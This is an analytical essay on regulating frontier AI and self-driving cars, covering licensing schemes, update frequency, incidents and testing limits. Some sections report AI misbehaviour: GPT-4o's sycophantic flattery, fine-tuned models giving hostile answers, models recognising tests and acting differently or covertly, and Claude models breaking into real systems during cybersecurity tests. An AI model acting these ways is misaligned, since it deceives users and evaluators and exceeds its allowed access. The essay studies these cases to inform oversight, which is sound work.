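The government first authorises the vehicle. The vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which means that it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching over it. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or the software's developer. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it must make sure that the vehicle keeps passing the test, including after every software update.

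For vehicles that will make whole journeys with nobody in charge on board, the Act also provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journeys and deal with problems on the road. The authorised entity is responsible if a robotaxi runs a red light, because it has to answer for how the vehicle drives, while the operator is responsible if a robotaxi breaks down across a junction and nobody at the control centre responds. One company can hold both roles.

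The government can suspend or withdraw either permission. The Act also provides for fines and for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and it makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information. Most of this depends on detailed regulations. The government said in 2025 that it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

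Countries that use UN vehicle rules are moving in a similar direction. UN Regulation 157 already allows type approval of systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so carmakers cannot yet use the new one.

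The draft requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, like an airline's, and to pass an audit of it. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The authority checks the argument and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious incidents.

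A safety case suits driving software because no test can include every situation on the road. A company might argue, for example, that its cars are safe in heavy rain because their sensors detect it and the cars slow down or stop. An assessor can look for weak steps in that argument. If later reports show cars speeding through downpours, the authority knows which part of the safety case has failed.

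### Cruise: suspended for what it did and what it left out

California had the authority to withdraw a self-driving company's permits well before either of these schemes existed, and used it in 2023 against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to run cars in San Francisco without a human driver.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

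Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had meant to play all of it but had internet trouble. They had decided to rely on the video to show what happened and did not point out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

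The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The company could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

Cruise fixed its software quickly but struggled to restore trust. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed the software that had made them pull over. Its chief executive resigned that month, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout, since the DMV had found no fault with its cars or its conduct.

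Because the DMV suspended Cruise on grounds of both safety and dishonesty, we can't know whether either alone would have been enough. But the case shows why a regulator needs to be able to act on a company's conduct. Cruise held the recordings and vehicle data, so the DMV could judge the cars properly only if the company told it what had happened. A regulator with power over the product alone could have ordered the software fix, but would then have had to rely on Cruise's account of whether the fix worked.

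### Utah: permission earned in stages

At a November 2024 meeting on generative AI, some FDA advisers compared regulating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to evaluating doctors, with standardised tests and supervised use. New doctors treat patients under supervision before working alone. These advisers also acknowledged that AI systems do not reason as people do, according to Sandalow and colleagues.

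Utah can relax some of its own rules for companies that test AI products under an agreement with its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can issue renewals in that class on its own.

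On 5 October 2026, a second pilot began with a system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review set out the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
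| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

By the calculation used earlier for rare side effects, if doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence to let an AI prescribe acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them, but it would be a poor basis for letting one prescribe blood thinners.

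The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced its underlying model after the 500th patient, the doctors' reviews would cover a system no longer in use, though the company's record of working safely with doctors would still be worth something. Utah could then restart the count at every update, which would discourage useful improvements, or it could adopt something like the FDA's change plans and let the count carry over after small changes.

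## What changes in a frontier AI system, and how long does evidence about it stay valid?

Utah could restart Nolla Health's count after every update if updates were rare. But a frontier developer may change some part of its service several times a week, although it replaces the model's weights much less often.

### How often each part changes

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. The first, Gemini 4 Argon, came out on 30 September and the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, an average gap of about 16 days. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its cheaper "Flash" class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Flash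 models had appeared roughly once a month, based on the count in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

Anyone can count named releases like these, but customers may not notice them. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so people who kept using the app got a model with different weights under the same product name.

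Developers also retrain models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved further training. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected a fairly subtle effect.

The software around the weights changes faster. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the tool's version number as 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 and 2.1.116 on 20 April. Most of the new versions probably contained only small fixes. But in the seven weeks up to 20 April, Anthropic also made three changes that noticeably worsened the tool, then undid or repaired all three. Counting the fixes, that is about one significant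 change every eight days. Anthropic introduced one new version of its Opus model in the same period.

It is therefore fair to say that the service changes weekly, but known changes to the weights are less frequent. The weights may change more often than that, since outsiders cannot count unannounced updates.

### Which test results each change can invalidate

The first section listed five parts of a frontier AI service. Further training of existing weights and changes to the serving software also matter for evidence. The serving software runs the model on the developer's computers and sends each request to one of them.

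| Change | Results it can invalidate | Results more likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Nearly all tests of the model | Tests of a separate filter on a fixed set of requests |
| Further training | Tests of behaviour, even on subjects the training did not cover | Findings that the model has a dangerous skill |
| Instructions | Tone, refusals and accuracy under normal settings | Tests that already used the most effective instructions |
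| Safety filters | How many dangerous requests get through, and how many harmless ones do not | Tests of the model without filters |
| Connected tools | What harm the model could do by acting, and whether text on a web page can hijack it | Tests of knowledge in plain conversation |
| Computing per answer | Scores on hard problems, including dangerous ones | Tests that covered every available setting |
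| Serving software | Accuracy and reliability on the affected computers | Tests of the same weights on other software |

Further training is riskier than it looks. The developer starts from a model it has already tested, but the training can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The researchers deliberately chose bad training data, so an ordinary update should do less damage, but a developer that retests only the subject it trained on could miss a change elsewhere.

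A filter can also stop working even if nobody changes it. Developers often train filters on examples of a model's dangerous answers, so a filter may miss a new model's dangerous answers if they are phrased differently.

The amount of computing a model uses per answer is hard to allow for in testing because more computing does not always improve results. Gemini 4 Neon has four settings, and it scores 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index at the highest, slightly more than at the second-highest. But on one test of visual reasoning, Artificial Analysis measured 33.4% at the second-highest setting and only 28.0% at the highest, so a tester who tries only the highest may miss the model's best performance. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that extra computing at the time of answering can also raise a model's capabilities in ways that rules based on the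 scale of its initial training don't capture.

Serving software has the least obvious effect. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer that model over the internet, and their versions can be compared. Artificial Analysis tested 103 such offerings of six models for its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), and 24 scored below its own copy by a statistically significant margin. Chance would normally explain only a handful. Some providers store the weights less precisely to save money, some cap the length of answers, and some have bugs. The tests covered reasoning, tool use and recall from long documents, so we don't know how much refusals of dangerous requests varied.

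### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

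The evidence before release was mostly favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update.

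OpenAI staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems could block a release. It also concluded that it should not treat any release as minor.

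### Grok's old instructions

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update, which was live for 16 hours, had accidentally brought back discarded instructions about how to interpret people's posts.

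xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Elon Musk, the company's founder, suggested otherwise in a post on 12 July. He said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both accounts could be right, since the same instructions might have done less harm with other weights. A regulator that had approved only the weights would have found no change in them.

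In its explanation, xAI did not describe any tests that the update had passed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company credited X's users with helping it spot problems quickly. Grok posts its replies in public, so thousands of people can see a bad one, whereas in a private chat each user would have seen only their own.

Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and then published them, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check that part of the service, but it may not reveal instructions that other code adds.

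### Claude's serving faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse, though Anthropic had not changed the model's weights. The dates and shares below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

- A routing error sent some requests to computers set up for much longer documents. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
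- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted some answers from three models between 25 August and 2 September. A few replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The routing error began on 5 August and grew worse on 29 August, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic later explained that on 29 August engineers had made a routine change to how they spread requests between computers. People would not normally consider this a change to the model.

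The Decoder reported that developers were sharing examples of poor answers by late August, and Anthropic opened an incident in early September. Anthropic said detailed reports from users had helped it isolate the faults. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and affected different people at different times, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests in more places.

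### Claude Code in 2026

Six months later, something similar happened to Claude Code. Users complained for weeks, and one of them, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published an explanation that traced the complaints to three changes.

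On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of ability on most tasks. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old setting on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to save computing when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several code reviews by people and by software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

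On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in most final replies. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Staff then ran a wider set of tests, removing the instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

This is the most informative of the four cases because Anthropic had tested each change and published the results. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and releases riskier changes gradually.

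All four cases became known within days or weeks because the people affected could see that something was wrong. A person who gets useful help with a biological weapon has no reason to report it, so a developer has to rely much more on tests to find failures like that.

### The cost of testing every version

Suppose a developer makes 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is still about 1 in 1,000, as it would be for a side effect that never appeared in a drug trial of 3,000 patients. If the developer changes the service every week and each change voids the result, it must make 156,000 attempts a year (52 × 3,000) to keep making the same claim.

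A large developer could afford that. Neon costs an average of $6.44 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, so a year of trials at that price would cost about $1 million. But a bound of 1 in 1,000 is fairly weak. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one relevant conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 500,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials a week and cost about $100 million a year for one kind of failure, before counting the work of judging the results.

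The trials must be independent, too. Thirty requests, each reworded 100 times, provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. The testers also need requests that resemble what real attackers would try.

Old evidence can still be used after a change if the developer can assume that the change does not raise the failure rate, or raises it by no more than a known amount. If each weekly change added at most 1 in 10,000 to the rate, the upper bound would double from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 after ten weeks and reach about 1 in 160 after a year. If no change had any effect on the rate, the developer could instead pool a year's trials, and 156,000 trials without a failure would lower the bound to about 1 in 52,000.

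Everything then depends on that assumption. Running more trials is a poor way to show that it is true, because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, ten times as many as in the original test. The developer needs an independent reason to think that the change cannot affect the failure. Engineers have such a reason for believing that a new route does not weaken an aircraft's wings, and a developer has one for a new payment page. A developer would find it much harder to be sure about a new line of instructions, as Anthropic found with its word limit.

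### Four versions in the queue

In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed that developers submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, as Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes. That proposal concerns models. If a regulator applied a 30-day review to every weekly change in a service, we could work out the queue by multiplying the rate of arrival by the length of the wait:

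(1 version / 7 days) × 30 days ≈ 4.3 versions

About four versions would be waiting at any time. When the first result arrived on day 30, the developer would already have submitted four newer versions, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. If the reviewers found a flaw in the first, they would have to check whether the others shared it. If only new models needed review, Google's pace in the autumn of 2026 would have kept about two in the queue.

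A developer could shorten the queue by combining its changes into one monthly release. But combining changes makes a fault harder to trace, and OpenAI's combined changes to GPT-4o caused a problem that testing them separately had not shown.

Urgent repairs would need different treatment. OpenAI first responded to the sycophancy problem by changing the instructions on the Sunday night. Under a strict version-by-version rule, that repair would have waited until late May, although the company could still have gone back to a version the regulator had already approved.

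The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by former AI officials from two US agencies, says that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements. I think this is right about evidence of safety but too strong about evidence of danger. If testers find that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, adding a filter or changing the model's tone will not remove the skill from the weights, so the finding may stay useful for as long as anyone runs those weights. But a finding that the model could not plan the attack may be out of date as soon as the developer connects a new tool.

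### Models that recognise tests

In the years before 2015, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models can also behave differently in tests, even if their developers did not intend it.

Joe Needham and colleagues studied the first step by giving models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. People scored 0.92.

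A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

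When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Early in 2026, Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model referred so often to being in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

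These results also make it harder to compare versions. If version 2 fails a safety test half as often as version 1, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested. A developer that repeats the same test cannot tell which from the score.

Product approval assumes that a product will behave in use as it did in tests, so a model that behaves differently when tested weakens approval whether or not the product changes. An operating licence also draws on other evidence, such as how quickly a company repairs faults and whether its staff can stop a release. Inspectors would still read the company's test results, though, and good testing procedures do not solve this problem. Records of real use are better evidence of how a model behaves, as road measurements were for Volkswagen's cars, but a regulator that waits for them may learn about a dangerous failure only after it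 has hurt someone.

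## Should the law attach to the model or to the company?

Some researchers want developers to get permission for each frontier model before they release it, or even before they train it, so that regulators can act without waiting for evidence of harm. Others think the law should apply to the company, because much of the danger depends on how the company trains, tests, guards and changes its models.

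### Permission before training and before release

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is widely available. Models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards.

Under the deployment licence they described, a developer would have to follow safety standards that match each release to the risk:

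- If an assessment found no severe risk, the developer could release the model without special limits.
- If the result was uncertain, the developer would restrict transfers of the weights and monitor the model, perhaps for a year.
- If the model was dangerous in some uses and safe in others, it would need strong safeguards.
- If nobody could control the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer would keep the model back and consider deleting it.

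The development licence in the same proposal, by contrast, might require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. The proposal compares this to US rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, which must register, carry out security checks and accept inspections. These duties mostly concern how an organisation works, so half of the proposal's case for approving models is close to a case for an operating licence. Anderljung and colleagues also thought either licence might be excessive for the models of 2023, and warned that acting too early could lock in poor rules.

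*Certified Safe* turns the idea of approval into a schedule based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose training was due to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 116 days to do that many. The process has five phases, separated by checkpoints:

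1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing it expects to use.
2. **Before training.** It submits the design, the training data, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities at several points during training. The regulator authorises training only if it can verify the forecast and the protections.
3. **Training.** The developer tests saved copies of the model as it goes. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through, and should improve a lot more, the regulator can pause the run. Meanwhile the two sides agree what the finished model must achieve and how to test it.
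4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them, possibly without revealing beforehand which ones.
5. **After release.** The developer reports incidents, accepts inspections and repeats some tests as people find new ways to get more out of the model.

A checkpoint before training has an advantage over one at release, since a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. But the schedule assumes a new generation of models every one or two years, which is far slower than Google's pace in the autumn of 2026. The certificate also covers only the model, not the systems companies build around it. If a developer retrained a released model to fix a safety problem, it would notify the regulator and might repeat a sample of the tests. New instructions or a new tool would matter only if they broke the certificate's conditions, although such changes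 caused several of the failures at xAI and Anthropic.

### Information and irreversible harm

Approval also makes companies produce information. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, drug makers must document their reasoning and decisions throughout development. The institute argues in its longer study that AI developers should have to show what their systems are good for and how they fail, because nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of both. It doubts that fines would have the same effect, since a large technology company can treat them as a routine cost.

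But the institute does not conclude that governments should approve frontier models. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, an AI Now Institute memo that preceded the study, finds that FDA-style review works best for a particular application. A regulator can test whether a program finds tumours in X-rays, but would struggle to list every harm a general-purpose model might cause. The memo suggests that financial regulation may offer a better guide for general-purpose models.

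A government could also get much of this information without a veto, by ordering companies to run tests and publish the results. The argument for a veto is that some harms cannot be undone. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time FDA staff recovered the last of it, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale.

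Inspectors can find the remaining bottles of a dangerous drug, but a government cannot recover every copy of a stolen model or recall a virus that someone has designed with a model's help and released. If a mistake could lead to something like that, permission has to come before the risky step, because no later penalty or correction would repair the damage.

This is a strong argument about timing, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the model should need permission. A regulator could also require permission in advance by barring a company from training any powerful model until the company's security was good enough.

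### Conditions that drugs meet and models may not

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing plus a regulator's power to veto a product. For drugs, they argue, the veto also encourages good conduct, because most of a company's future profit depends on drugs the regulator has yet to approve.

Approval works this way only if, among other conditions, the regulator can tell what the product is. A drug is a molecule, but developers and customers keep changing a model, so someone has to decide when it becomes a new product. Reports of harm are also harder to combine than with drugs, because a regulator may learn little about one version from a report about another.

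The regulator must also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades learning to detect and measure the damage. With AI, experts may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate how likely it is, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare the problem to stress tests of financial institutions, which before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses have the same limitation, because they mostly try what people have already imagined.

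A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal and use an unreleased model. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules and still cause harm in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. Regulators also see much less of what AI developers do than of what banks do. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

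Carpenter and Ezell think approval is still possible despite these problems. Training a frontier model takes so much money, electricity and computing that a regulator might detect it from data-centre records. If the cost keeps the number of developers small, the regulator could watch them all. Tests could also improve. The FDA began without a veto over most drugs. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. AI regulation could similarly start with registration and reporting, and add approval once regulators knew what to test.

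Under this gradual approach, as its proponents acknowledge, the worst harm might happen while regulators are still learning. Catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start, but developers have the least reliable tests for those risks. A regulator could therefore delay a harmless model for months and still approve a dangerous one.

### Why training compute became a poor trigger

An approval law also needs a trigger, and most proposals have based it on the amount of computing used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that this became a poor trigger within about a year.

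The main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That figure was a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4, and no research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The threshold made sense as long as developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones.

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, an early example of a model that does better when it uses more computing per answer. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. Other developers soon copied the method, so training compute became a weaker guide to what a model could do.

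Even the total number of operations is open to dispute. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data and 1 × 10^25 to rerun a part that crashed. The model crosses the threshold only if the law counts all three. Two American states could count differently, and a company near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the lower count.

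A law could instead apply to models with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. That is closer to what regulators care about, but it gives developers a reason not to look for such abilities. It also assumes that experts agree on how to measure these abilities, when one purpose of regulation is to find out how.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's evidence is persuasive against using training compute alone. It is weaker against model approval itself, since a regulator could combine compute with test results or update the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators would struggle to keep up, and that no one has proposed a better measure based on the model.

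### Risks that no single model explains

Their more fundamental objection is that some of the risk is not in any model, so even a perfect threshold would not address it. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous project. A review of the company's latest model could miss all of these.

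Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a capable model that can carry out long tasks but contains no knowledge of how to make pathogens, and a weaker one that does. Each might pass its own review. Whether anyone could combine them depends on how the company controls access.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks because a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing its money badly, whereas a drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. An AI service is closer to the bank in this respect, as the faults in serving Claude in 2025 showed. Regulators can use the comparison to decide where to look, but they may still act too late on what they find, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

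Events in 2026 gave some support to the argument for attaching the law to the company. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered these tests. If a model already had approval, that approval would not have prevented the configuration error.

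Anthropic concluded that the models were part of the problem too, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A good review of the models might have found that tendency. *Certified Safe* would also require developers to run dangerous tests in a protected environment, but that rule governs how a company conducts its tests, and an inspector would check it by examining the test set-up. Anthropic's later remedy also changed company practice. After finding other unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

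### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. That threshold would cover a handful of companies and exempt most start-ups, and they expect the list of covered companies to change more slowly than the models do.

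This is entity-based regulation, in which a feature of the company triggers the rules. It need not involve an operating licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, but they mention options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

The trigger of a rule and its content are separate choices. The table gives an example of each combination.

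| | Duties about each model | Duties about the company |
|---|---|---|
| **A model triggers the law** | Get approval for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | After training one such model, vet staff and protect secret methods |
| **Company spending triggers the law** | Get approval for every new model once spending passes $1 billion | Once spending passes $1 billion, appoint a chief risk officer |

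A law can therefore use a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers and still regulate each company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this design as a sensible intermediate step. Counting operations would still matter, but less, because a company that had crossed the threshold once would have duties for everything it did.

Putting the duties on the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It would also report any decision likely to increase abilities substantially or add a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were important enough to report, much as airlines and carmakers judge their own changes, and a company in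 a hurry might leave out some that it should have reported.

A developer could try to avoid the spending trigger by splitting $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries with $400 million each. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and the split would be hard to hide in an industry with so few large developers. Shared costs may cause more trouble, because if a company uses the same data centre for advertising and AI research, its accountants have some freedom in deciding how much of the bill belongs to each.

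### Small companies and copied models

The more serious objection is that a company can be dangerous without spending $1 billion. According to *Certified Safe*, the best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion had outperformed it. If that pattern continues, a much smaller company could have an ability in two or three years that only the largest developers have today. It might get there sooner by training its model on a larger model's answers, or by starting from published or stolen weights.

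Any of these companies might stay under the spending threshold, but many would stay under a compute threshold too, because their advantage is needing less computing. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would cover them in principle. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a trigger might be reasonable for systems that clearly have highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers used it cautiously. Outside testers would have to do some of the testing, because the developer has a reason not to look for these abilities.

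They say they have no very good answer to the wider problem of dangerous models that many people can build. If only a few smaller companies had such models, a second set of company rules might cover them. If thousands of people did, a government would have to restrict who could own or run a model, which would greatly reduce personal liberty and be of doubtful effect. They favor putting more effort into protecting power grids and other essential systems from attack.

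Company rules can do more than model rules to prevent theft, because the original developer is a large company with something to protect. Neither can rule it out, though. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research suggesting that even heavy spending on security may not keep out the most capable states.

### Regulating how people use AI

Some critics would focus on the context in which a model is used, rather than on the model or its developer. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare a large pickup truck driven slowly by an experienced driver with a small Fiat driven at 90 miles an hour by a teenager. The Fiat is more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a small model that helps make medical decisions may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory.

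Under one proposal, regulators or industry bodies would ask whether a model's training data suits its intended use. A model trained mainly on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and further training may not fully fix the problem. Developers would disclose what data they used, and customers would see a rating of where the model was likely to be reliable. Ratings could expire, sooner in some fields than in others.

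Rules for hospitals and employers would help with unreliable medical advice or biased hiring, which can come from models of any size. They would do little about a model that deceives its users, because users can't inspect what happened in training. They also would not have covered Anthropic's internal tests.

Use-based rules can also heavily burden people who have never built a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees it.

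The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Frazier and Reddie would keep compute as a secondary trigger for closer scrutiny, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses need their own rules. A hospital regulator could test a diagnostic tool while another authority supervised the company that trained the underlying model.

### The cost of waiting

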